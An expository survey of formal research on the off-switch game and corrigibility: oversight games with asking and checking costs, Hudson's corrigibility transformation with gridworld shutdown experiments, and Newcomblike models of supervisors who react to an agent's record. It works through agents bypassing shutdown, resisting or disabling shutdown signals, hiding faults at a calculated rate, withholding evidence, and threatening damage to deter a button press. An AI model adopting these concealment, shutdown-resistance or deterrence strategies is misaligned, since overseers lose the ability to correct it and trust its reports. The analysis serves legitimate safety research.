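Chance picks a state of the world, S, and the human and the agent each make one private observation of it. They then play one round of the off-switch game. Both players receive u_a(S) if the act happens and u_o(S) if it doesn't, whoever made the decision. Asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and both players know the rules.

The agent's policy gives its choice after each observation it might make, and the response rule does the same for the human. Garber and colleagues look for the policy and response rule that together produce the highest expected payoff, so the response rule is part of the solution.

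In the main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
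|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits, and the human can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human switches the agent off. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human lets it run. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. In the best pair of policies, the human follows the same rule, but the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

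The agent therefore bypasses the off switch even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals. When the agent has legacy code, its expected payoff is 1 if it runs the code without asking and −0.5 if it asks, because the human would approve the code only on the version where it fails.

Waiting also conveys information. The agent asks only about modern code, so a human who receives a request knows that the code is modern. If the agent instead ran modern code without asking and asked only about legacy code, the human should let the code run on version 1.0 and press on version 2.0. This reverses the earlier rule, even though the request looks the same. Policy-independence fails because the right answer depends on the policy behind the request.

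This second pair of policies earns only 0.75, yet neither the human nor the agent can improve on it unless the other changes too. Finding the best pair can also be hard. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves large cases quickly.

### More information and less waiting

When one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, some optimal pair of policies leaves every decision to that player, even if that player doesn't know the full state. Under this pair, the agent always waits if the better-informed player is the human and never waits if it is the agent. In the original game, the human is the better-informed player.

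Between these extremes, better information never lowers the payoff of the best pair. One set of observations is better than another if adding noise separately to each player's observation would produce the other set. The noise may depend on a random signal that the players share, as long as the signal is unrelated to the state. Noise that mixes the two players' observations can raise the payoff. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and acting is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If each player sees one number, the best pair earns 0.75. If the human learns only whether the numbers differ, and the agent learns nothing, the best pair earns 1.

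Better information does not always make the agent wait more. In a second version of the file example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always wait. If the human sees the whole number, the agent should run type A without asking and wait only with type B. The expected payoffs of the two policies, each with the human's best reply, change places:

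| What the human sees | Agent always waits | Agent waits only with type B |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 5/6 |
| Whole number | 7/6 | 4/3 |

A human who knows the full version number can refuse type B on version 1.0, where it does the most damage, and accept it on version 1.1. This works best if every request is about type B, so the agent stops asking about type A.

Taking information away from the agent can also make it wait for the human less often. In another example, an assistant can fix all the bugs in a program. This always helps novice programmers, but it helps experts only when there are many bugs. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs asks first unless there are many. If it can't distinguish some from many, it asks only when there are few, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

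Although the human gets the highest payoff available in every case, Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, so an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise it could still do harm. This is a good reason to distrust the assumption of a shared payoff, but it comes from outside the model. They also leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The examples do show that a designer can't treat a fall in the number of requests as a sign that oversight has got worse, or a rise as a sign that it has improved.

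### Reports before the decision

Garber and colleagues add a round of messages that both players send simultaneously before acting, and that don't themselves change the payoff. Making more messages available never lowers the best possible payoff. If the agent has enough messages to report its whole observation, some optimal pair of strategies has it do so and then always wait. In the first file example, the human would then run the code in exactly the two cases where it works, and the payoff would rise to 2.

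A full report is also valuable in the disclosure example if the agent shares the human's payoffs of 8 for a sound change and −4 for a faulty one. Without a report, the human would let the change run, because it is worth 2 on average. With a report, the expected payoff is 4, the same as with disclosure in the off-switch game. This agent would give up as much as 2 points to write the report, whereas the causally indifferent agent would skip it to save 0.2.

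A partial report can instead make the agent wait less. In one example, the agent can make any of three observations. With no messages, it does best by always waiting, which earns 7.5. With two messages, it can earn 9.75 by acting alone on one observation and waiting on the other two, sending a different message for each. The observation on which it acts alone can be made as likely as we like, so a single extra message seems enough to move the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting.

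The example as printed does not quite prove this. An agent that always waits and uses the same message for two of its observations also earns 9.75. Slightly raising one of the payoffs for acting alone breaks the tie, so the result still stands. With a third message, the agent can report everything it observes and go back to always waiting. Limiting the human's messages can also make the agent wait less, because it hears less from the human before deciding.

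### A human who ignores why the agent is asking

The human in these examples draws the right conclusion from the fact that the agent is asking. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this fact and lets an act go ahead whenever its expected value is positive given the human's own observation. This human satisfies policy-independence. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead about other players.

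More information can leave this human worse off. Suppose the human may see which of three situations they are in, the agent sees A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who can see which situation they are in approves only in situation 1, because acting in situation 2 is worth −0.5 on average. The agent always waits, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If the human can see only whether they are in situation 3, they approve in situations 1 and 2, where acting is worth 0.25 on average. The agent then switches itself off when it sees B and waits when it sees A, which raises the expected payoff to 1/2.

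An agent that wants what the human wants therefore has a reason to keep the human ignorant. The reason disappears if the human understands the agent's policy. In situation 2, a human who knew that the agent asks only when it sees A would approve, and would earn 1/2 with nothing hidden.

### When asking and checking have a price

In these games, the human loses nothing by paying attention to the agent. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, add penalties for both asking and checking, and their game runs for many steps. At each step, a pretrained agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent either acts on the proposal or asks the human about it, while the human either trusts the agent or checks. The control layer and the human choose at the same time, so the human decides whether to check without knowing whether the control layer has asked. The human can replace the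 action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and the human checks. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

By their main theorem, if the agent does at least as well by acting in some state as by asking there, the human does not lose by the change. The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which the two players' values share a common part, Φ:

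V_agent = Φ(agent's policy, human's policy) + W_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ(agent's policy, human's policy) + W_human(agent's policy)

When the agent switches from asking to acting, W_agent stays the same, so any gain to the agent is a gain in Φ. The human shares that gain, but W_human might fall. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, requires that W_human never falls when the agent acts instead of asking.

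The proof compares the agent's two options while holding the human's policy fixed. Overman and Bayati extend it to a series of changes by the agent, but they also keep the human's policy fixed, so the proof does not cover a supervisor who gradually checks less as the agent asks less.

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward, but this makes their values equal and the theorem trivial. Another construction makes shutdown the only correction and requires the proposed action to be worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. A faulty change in the disclosure example doesn't meet this requirement, because it is worth 4 to the agent and −4 to the human. If the players' rewards are the same except for private terms of at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. In the gridworld, γ is 0.99, so the human can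 lose up to 400κ.

In the experiments, the shared reward consists mainly of a penalty for each unsafe action and small charges for asking and checking. The gridworld uses 50 for the penalty and 0.1 for each charge. In a single dangerous state, ignoring later steps, the players face these payoffs:

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

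It is an equilibrium for the agent to ask and the human to check, but it is also an equilibrium for the agent to act and the human to trust. The second holds because asking a human who isn't looking wastes 0.1, and so does checking an agent that hasn't asked. A second theorem shows that some safe pair of policies needs the least oversight, and that neither player would leave it for another safe policy. The theorem does not show that the players will find that pair, and the convergence result that Overman and Bayati cite guarantees only that they will reach some equilibrium.

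The human's best rate of checking depends on how often the agent asks. If the agent asks in a dangerous state with probability x, checking is better than trusting by 50x − 0.1, so the human should check as long as x is above 0.2 per cent. If x falls below that, the human should stop checking, and the agent then has no reason to ask. Because the threshold is so low, the safe pair is easy to reach from a random start. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 50, the threshold would be 20 per cent. A real supervisor might check an agent more closely if it stopped asking, but in this game checking has no effect unless the agent has asked.

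The simulated players found safe policies. In the gridworld, lava appears on the agent's usual route after the agent has been trained, and the human can only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Both players began by intervening about half the time and settled at 28.2 per cent, while the violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero.

Overman and Bayati also built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as e-mail and payment services. They trained the agent and its overseer, a second language model, on the same reward. After training, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky states and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the overseer checked in 99.8 per cent of risky states and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. These results are evidence that two learners can coordinate their asking and checking, but a human overseer would not have had that training, and Overman and Bayati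 leave tests with people to future work.

### Ranking deference above the task

An agent could also wait regardless of what it expects the human to reply. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives it five utilities, in order of priority:

1. Deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or for switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch carries a penalty for any change in the expected chance that the off switch works.
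3. Truthfulness scores 1 if every message the agent sends is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact carries a penalty for changing the expected value of a range of other goals.
5. The task has an ordinary utility, which must lie between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α1 to α5. The gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the safety utilities. For deference, the condition is

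α1 > α3 + α4/2 + B × α5.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round, partially observable game, an optimal agent with these utilities waits after every observation. The score for waiting is the same whether the human then approves or presses the off switch, so the agent defers even to a human who makes mistakes or approves everything. The agent's highest-ranked utility has as-if independence built in. Giving the human more information can't make this agent wait less, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found don't occur.

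Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy the conditions for corrigibility and still leave the human worse off, and that an agent can benefit the human while violating them. Unlike the guarantee that the agent waits, a guarantee of benefit depends on the human's reply. It requires Nayebi to assume that the human is vigilant and that shutting down immediately has an expected value of at least 0.

In the disclosure example, suppose the agent must wait but can choose what to report, and its task utility still wrongly awards 4 for a faulty change. Its expected task utility is 4 if it reports everything, but 6 if it sends no message, because the human then lets the change run. Under Nayebi's definition, an agent that sends no messages gets the maximum score for truthfulness, since none of its messages is false. The agent therefore asks for permission and withholds the evidence, unless silence affects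 the second or fourth utility.

The human in this case is vigilant and gains 2, so the theorem holds, but a full report would have given them 4. If the task utility matched the human's own, the agent would have a reason to report. The human's protection against the agent's silence therefore depends on the task utility, even though the four utilities above it are meant to guard against that utility.

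The deference score also discourages the agent from switching itself off. If only the agent knows that an act would be disastrous, it must still propose the act to the human and rely on a truthful warning to prevent it.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, and to agents that create other agents, provided the new agents inherit the same utilities. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + B × α5. The margin for low impact is less than α4, while M is more than 4 × α4 because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the theorem covers only agents that give very little weight to later rounds, and these have the least reason to resist shutdown. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is narrower still, because it requires the expected task utility in the worst safe case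 to be at least B, the maximum possible task utility.

### Agents that may move first

A second agent changes the value of waiting even if the human's rule stays the same. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, let each of two agents take one of two actions or ask the human to choose for it. The human chooses well with probability p and badly otherwise, whatever policies the agents follow. Dable-Heath and colleagues defend this fixed rule by arguing that a person is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world well enough to respond strategically. They call a game corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

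In one case, the agents share a payoff but don't know which of two games they are playing, and they think the two are equally likely. If both ask, they get 4 when the human chooses well and 1 when the human chooses badly. An agent that picks its own action and leaves only its partner's to the human gets, on average, at best 3.5 when the human chooses well and 2 when the human chooses badly. Asking is better when p, the probability that the human chooses well, is above 2/3. The same threshold applies if the partner doesn't ask.

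The pattern is less orderly if one of the possible games resembles rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best action depends on the other's. An agent with some beliefs about which game it is playing becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less reliable. This behaviour would be hard to predict by testing either agent alone.

These agents choose at the same moment, so neither can act while the other is waiting for an answer. An extension of the hotel example shows what happens when one can. Suppose Rob and another guest's assistant both want the last room, and an assistant that books at once beats one that stops to ask. If both book at once, or both ask and both get approval, each has an even chance of the room. The two guests' values for it are independent but have the same distribution, and both guests answer perfectly. Missing the room is worth 0. Rob's expected payoffs are then:

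| Value of the room | Rob's choice | Rival asks | Rival books at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | Ask | 12.6 | 0 |
| Between −40 and 60 | Book at once | 10 | 5 |
| Between −10 and 90 | Ask | 22.3 | 0 |
| Between −10 and 90 | Book at once | 40 | 20 |

Without a rival, Rob would ask in both versions. With one, he asks in the first version only if he thinks the probability that the other assistant will ask too is above about 66 per cent. In the second, he books at once whatever the other assistant does. The other assistant is in the same position, so both book and each expects 20, although each would expect 22.3 if both asked. Alice can't restore Rob's reason to wait by answering more carefully, because her answers are already perfect. She would need an agreement with the other guest, or a hotel that accepted only bookings a guest had approved.

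## People who react to the kind of agent they face

In the hotel example, Alice gives the same answer whatever sort of assistant asks her. People who supervise real agents judge an agent's goals from its record, its maker or its code, and may stop one agent for conduct they would accept from another. The assumption of policy-independence rules this out. Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation shows what a design can still guarantee without that assumption.

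### Rewarding an act for what refusal would have achieved

Hudson treats shutdown as a kind of goal update, since an agent that shuts down and an agent that receives a new goal both stop pursuing the old one. A goal consists of a reward function R and a discount factor γ. As in Q-learning, Q(s, a) is the value under the original goal of taking action a in state s. The transformation has four steps.

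1. Make the goal myopic. The agent receives Q(s, a) immediately for choosing a, and γ becomes 0, so it no longer cares about later rewards. This does not yet make it accept updates, because an act that prevents an update has a high Q.
2. Let the agent refuse updates for free. Every act now has two versions: a₀ refuses any update that arrives, and a₁ accepts it. An agent that can refuse for nothing wastes its effort if it blocks the channel or hides from its supervisors.
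3. Give both versions the reward for refusing, Q(s, a₀), so that actually refusing gains nothing.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The new reward is therefore

R_C(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀) and R_C(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ.

Suppose an agent expects 10 for walking straight to a target and refusing shutdown on the way, and 9 for first taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal. With a bonus δ of 0.5, walking straight there and accepting shutdown earns 10.5, while the detour earns at most 9.5. The agent gets the bonus whether or not a signal arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also gets its reward after choosing an act but before carrying it out, so it can't use the act to tamper with the reward.

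In the disclosure example, refusing every press gives the same scores as holding the button up. The transformed agent therefore takes the small job, as the causally indifferent agent did, and accepts any press.

The transformed agent can actually refuse, so it does not have to imagine a mechanism that jams the button. Its predictions about refusal stay accurate only if it sometimes refuses, as Hudson acknowledges in *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, an informal account of the same work. Hudson conjectures that the rate of refusal could fall towards zero during training, and suggests deciding at random, independently for each request, whether the agent refuses, so that it will eventually comply if people repeat an important request.

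This makes people's reaction to a refusal part of what the agent learns. If they respond by cutting the power, Q(s, a₀) is lower for any act that would have led them to press the button. As with the jammed button, if people stop a refusing agent by other means more than half the time, hiding scores highest.

Hudson extends the method to agents that the first agent creates. The first agent can refuse updates to these agents as well as to itself, so it gains nothing by making them resistant. It also receives a penalty larger than any possible gain if it creates an agent that does not pass corrigibility on. This solves the problem of the disobedient construction machinery only if the designers can list in advance the acts that create such agents. Hudson acknowledges that nobody has a comprehensive definition of creating an agent.

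### Shutdown tiles and supervised fruit

Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a target, and its route crosses two tiles that each send a shutdown signal with probability 0.9. Only one tile is a designated channel, whose signal the agent can refuse. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one active and accept its signal. Hudson trained 64 agents in each of five ways. The results with both tiles initially active were as follows.

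| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 87.5% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 48.4% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% | 10.9% |

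The transformed agents rarely reached the target because the signal usually came and they accepted it. When the designated tile was off from the start, all of them reached the target. Most of the agents that could not refuse the signal resisted by disabling the tile instead.

In the second gridworld, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it has a 90 per cent chance of triggering an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Where fruit covered 60 per cent of the tiles, standard agents picked 7.8 supervised fruits per run and rejected about 95 per cent of updates. Agents that could not reject updates picked only 0.3, because they learned to avoid supervision.

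The transformed agents accepted 97.7 per cent of updates there, and agents given a large reward for accepting took 96.4 per cent. The gap widened as fruit became scarcer. With fruit on 20 per cent of the tiles, the transformed agents accepted 95.0 per cent and the agents with the large reward 74.4 per cent. Agents with the large reward often ignored a ripe fruit next to them and went looking for a supervised one.

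In both gridworlds, the chance of a signal is the same for every kind of agent. The experiments therefore test whether training can produce the intended ranking of acts in a world that satisfies policy-independence by construction. In a later test with language models, only describing the transformed goal in a prompt also greatly reduced attempts to escape shutdown.

### What the theorem assumes about people

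Hudson's Theorem 1 applies to any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Under the theorem, the transformed version of such a goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would stay the same if someone guaranteed that designated updates would not take effect. Until the first update request, an agent with the transformed goal also does as well, by the original goal's measure, as one that pursues the original goal directly.

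Only the claim about performance needs Condition 1. Leaving aside the chance that the goal itself changes, the condition is that for any two goals G₁ and G₂,

Pr(s′ | s, a, G₁) = Pr(s′ | s, a, G₂),

where s and s′ describe everything except the agent's goal. For the people included in s and s′, this is policy-independence.

The proof of corrigibility does not need this. The agent compares its acts by Q(s, a₀), which is already calculated as if it refuses updates, so a guarantee against updates changes none of the scores. People who distrust the agent may lower some of those scores, but the scores still do not depend on whether an update would go through.

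Hudson expects violations of Condition 1 to favour the transformed goal, because people are probably more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent. This is plausible for decisions about how much access to give the agent, but less clear for decisions about how often to interrupt it. An agent known to accept every request gives people a reason to send trivial or hostile ones. The theorem's comparison ends at the first request, so it would not include the resulting loss.

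Hudson adds that when Condition 1 fails, having a goal may no longer be the best way to achieve it. An agent that wants only task utility might get more of it if it wanted something else, because people would then treat the agent differently.

The transformation also depends on how the agent reasons. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent ranks acts by what they cause, and lists this assumption among its biggest theoretical limitations. Hudson believes training will tend to produce agents that reason this way. A commenter replied that language models can follow other decision theories, and that training adjusts a whole policy, which may teach an agent to think about policies too. Hudson thought training would select against this by default and developers could also train against it explicitly, but worried the result would not be robust.

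This disagreement matters because myopia removes the motive to protect a goal only if the agent judges each choice by that choice's own consequences. An agent that chose a single policy for all its steps could notice that the policy also produced its current state, and that this state limits how much it can earn.

### Environments that respond to a policy

Bell and colleagues introduce their model with an example about self-driving cars. A company has its car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days go better because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time, so the company makes all its cars careful. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, so they start to cut in front of them. Journeys take longer than they did on the experiment's careful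 days, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of real drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars.

The experiment measured the effect of a careful act while people's beliefs about the policy stayed fixed, so it could not measure the effect of a careful policy once people know about it. To represent this difference, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which the next state and the reward may depend on the agent's policy π as well as its act. The reward becomes R(s, a, s′, π), which can change with π even if s, a and s′ stay the same.

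The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts your policy and puts money in a closed box only if they predict you will take that box alone and leave a second one behind. In Bell and colleagues' version, taking one box earns 10 with a probability equal to the policy's chance of taking one box, and otherwise nothing. Taking both always earns 5 more than taking one would, so it is the better act under any given policy. But an agent that always takes one box earns 10, while one that always takes both earns 5.

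A supervisor could create the same situation by giving each type of agent useful tools in proportion to how often it reports its mistakes. Each report would lose the agent 5 points, but an agent that always reports would earn twice as much as one that never does.

Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary decision process is enough if the predictor guesses the act itself with a fixed accuracy, because the guess is then another consequence of the act. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who detects one concealed fault in five raises no new difficulty, but a difficulty does arise if the supervisor watches more closely after learning that this type of agent often conceals faults.

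Earlier work had moved in this direction. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) argued that a Newcomb-like formulation better suits the interaction of people and machines. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, the environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in situations that never arise, much as a supervisor might test a copy of an agent before trusting it.

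### Suspicion that follows the agent's record

One change makes the disclosure example Newcomblike. Disclosing is still worth 4, but people now also stop a silent agent with probability h, where h is the share of cases in which agents of that type hide. Hiding is then worth 5(1 − h). The small job is worth 3.25, so it is never the best option.

If agents of a given type have always disclosed, people are not suspicious when one is silent. An agent of this type that assumes h will be 0 whatever it does expects 5 from hiding, so it hides every time. Once people learn this, h becomes 1 and the agent gets 0. Its estimate was correct for a single concealed change but not for a policy of concealment.

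The average payoff of an agent that hides in a share h of cases is

(1 − h) × 4 + h × 5(1 − h) = 4 + h − 5h².

The last column of the table uses the human's own values from the off-switch game, where a concealed change is worth 1 to the human on average if it runs.

| Share of cases hidden, h | Disclosing is worth | Hiding is worth | Agent's average | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
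| 0.1 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 3.69 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's best policy is to hide in one case in ten. If it hides in one case in five, neither option is better than the other. The agent then earns the same as it would by always disclosing, and the human loses 0.64.

### Which policies a learner can settle on

A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is among the best acts for an agent that follows that policy. In the example, always disclosing is not ratifiable, because hiding would be worth 5 to an agent that always discloses. Always hiding is not ratifiable either, because disclosing would then be worth 4 and hiding 0. Hiding in one case in ten is also not ratifiable, because hiding is then worth 4.5 and disclosing only 4. The only ratifiable policy is to hide in one case in five (h = 0.2), where the two acts are worth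 the same.

Value-based learners, such as Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how much each act is worth and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided it keeps trying every act, grows greedier over time, and forms accurate estimates whenever its policy settles. If it regularly took an inferior act, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, the learner can settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5 instead of the 10 from taking only one. In the disclosure variant, it cannot settle on the best policy.

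A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. A policy of always disclosing meets this condition because the agent never finds out that it could get away with hiding. The best policy still does not meet this condition.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, as people would if they estimated h from a growing record of cases. It may not exist if people respond abruptly. Suppose they ignore silence until a type of agent has hidden in more than 10 per cent of cases, and from then on stop every silent agent. Hiding is worth 5 and is the better act up to the threshold, but it is worth 0 and is the worse act beyond it, so no policy is ratifiable. The agent does best by hiding in exactly 10 per cent of cases, which gives it an average of 4.1.

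The existence of a ratifiable policy doesn't ensure that a learner will reach it. This depends partly on how the learner explores.

- An ε-greedy learner takes the act that looks best, except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it takes another. It can never steadily hide in one case in five, so in the variant its policy never settles. While it discloses, its occasional experiments with hiding earn close to 5. When their average passes 4, it switches to hiding, people become suspicious, and the average falls again. Over time there are about four successful experiments for each deliberate attempt that people stop. As the experiments become rarer, so do the relapses, and the learner discloses in nearly every case without ever giving up hiding for good.
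- A softmax learner takes each act with a probability that rises with its estimated value, and it becomes greedier as a "temperature" falls. Bell and colleagues tested it on a problem in which Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in one of two cities. Meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, and escaping is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two times in three. Over thousands of simulated runs, the learner reached this policy reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. The disclosure variant has a similar structure, since hiding loses value the more often the agent does it, so a softmax learner would presumably settle at h = 0.2.

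Neither softmax nor ε-greedy learners always converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges. They conjecture the same for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In their simulations, ε-greedy learners drifted between acts in swings that grew longer. If an agent's honesty towards its supervisors varied like this, an inspection could fall entirely within a long honest stretch.

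These theorems do not cover policy-gradient methods, which Bell and colleagues leave to further work. In the disclosure variant, a basic policy-gradient method increases the rate of hiding, h, in proportion to hiding's advantage over disclosing on the cases it samples. That advantage is 5(1 − h) − 4, which reaches zero at h = 0.2. The true slope of the agent's average payoff is 1 − 10h, which reaches zero at h = 0.1. The two differ because the basic method treats the rewards for each act as fixed while it changes the policy. This counts against the commenter's suggestion that training a whole policy amounts to reasoning about policies, since the algorithm's adjustments do not account for how people respond to them.

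A method that tries whole policies and compares their total scores could find h = 0.1 if each trial lasted long enough for people to notice the policy and react. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For small Newcomb-like problems, it implements an agent that plans for the worst expected outcome among a set of hypotheses.

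Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an agent maximises an overseer's score, its behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate what an act is worth. In Hudson's design, a second part of the neural network does the scoring by predicting Q. If it learns the value of hiding from cases in which people had no reason for suspicion, it will give hiding a value of 5 even when the agent is about to hide every time.

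### Commitment and deterrence

The agent earns 4.05 only if it discloses in nine cases out of ten, although hiding would earn it half a point more in each of them. An agent that decides case by case won't disclose, so it has to commit to the policy, and people need some way of seeing that it has. Game theorists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader and the player who responds a follower. Bell and colleagues suggest that a car company might be the leader and other drivers the followers. They prefer their own model for such cases because it doesn't require the followers to choose the best response. Most drivers probably don't reason rationally about rare crashes, and they work from a simplified picture of how the cars behave. In the partially observable off-switch game, by contrast, the human's rule was the best response to the agent's policy.

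Commitment also becomes less valuable when people judge several agents together. Suppose n companies run similar agents, and people base h on all of them. A company that hides more often gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the added suspicion. If each company chooses its best rate given the others' rates, each agent hides in a share

n / (5(n + 1))

of cases. This is 0.1 for one company and 0.16 for four, and it approaches 0.2 as the number grows. With many companies, then, even agents whose makers choose whole policies end up close to where case-by-case learners do.

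The human can also be the one who commits to a policy. A human who judges a silent agent's change on its merits will let it run, because the change is worth 1 on average and stopping it is worth 0. An agent that knows this always hides, so the human gets 1. If the human commits to stopping silent agents more than 20 per cent of the time, the agent does better by disclosing, and the human gets 4 without having to carry out the threat against this agent.

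Suspicion based only on the agent's record deters hiding less well, because a type of agent with a clean record can start hiding at almost no risk. If people react more strongly and stop silent agents with probability 2h, the agent's best rate of hiding falls from 0.1 to 0.05, but not to zero. The fixed rule does better because it applies to every silent agent, whatever its record, and so satisfies policy-independence. But it also stops agents that are silent because they have nothing to report.

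Deterrence works only on an agent that would lose something by being stopped. The transformed agent ranks its options as if it could refuse every press of the shutdown button, so the threat of a press does not affect the ranking. In this example, it prefers disclosing to hiding because hiding takes effort. If hiding saved effort, it would prefer hiding no matter how often people stopped silent agents. To deter it, people would have to threaten something that a refusal could not prevent, such as giving it no further work. The agent would then have a reason to avoid that outcome by any means it had.

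An agent that can commit itself might also deter the human from pressing the shutdown button. Suppose that after a press the agent can do damage worth −5 to the human, at a loss of 1 to itself. A human who sees a faulty change and believes the threat will let the change run, because −4 is better than −5. The agent then earns 6 from disclosing instead of 4, and never has to do the damage. A method that compares whole policies could find this policy. A value-based learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on it as long as people sometimes press anyway, because after a press the agent always does better by shutting down without doing the damage. Such a learner cannot make the threat credible, and the same limitation keeps it from the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

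## Definitions that make the agent answerable for the human's reaction

An agent that threatens to do damage if the human presses the shutdown button may never have to carry out the threat, because the human may be deterred from pressing it. The agent would then pass a test of whether it obeys a press. Several researchers have therefore proposed definitions of good conduct that also cover the agent's effect on the human's decision. Most of these definitions describe the behaviour a designer should want but not how to produce it.

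### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the causal diagram of Carey and Everitt, H is the human's request, S is whether the agent shuts down, and U is the human's utility. H = 0 is a request to shut down (a button press), and S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has created have shut down. Because the agent's decision to obey is separate from S, the model can represent an agent that decides to stop but can't because it has built machinery that ignores the button. It can also represent a human who shuts the agent down regardless of what it decides.

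They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If anything sets the request to "shut down", the agent shuts down.
- Vigilance: the human presses whenever, given what they have observed, E[U] is lower than the utility they would expect if the agent shut down.
- Caution: the utility the human would expect if the agent always shut down is at least 0, where 0 is whatever level the human counts as neutral.

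Any such policy is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. The human's possible observations fall into two groups. In the first, what the agent is going to do is worse in expectation than a shutdown, so a vigilant human presses, an obedient agent stops, and the human gets the value of a shutdown. In the second, what the agent is going to do is at least as good in expectation as a shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well as with a shutdown whatever they observe, and so also on average. By caution, a shutdown is worth at least 0 on average, so the policy is beneficial.

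Obedience requires the agent to stop whenever a request is set from outside, which is stricter than stopping at every press the human actually makes. If the human presses only when a change has a fault, an agent could stop each time and still be disposed to ignore a press on a change without one. Stopping at every actual press is enough for the proof, but it gives no protection if the human's habits change.

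The human may follow any response rule, including a bad one. Someone who presses the shutdown button every time is vigilant, though they get no use out of the agent. The agent must choose a policy under which this particular human's rule is good enough. Vigilance depends on what the agent will do, so the same person, pressing in the same circumstances, can be vigilant towards one agent and not towards another.

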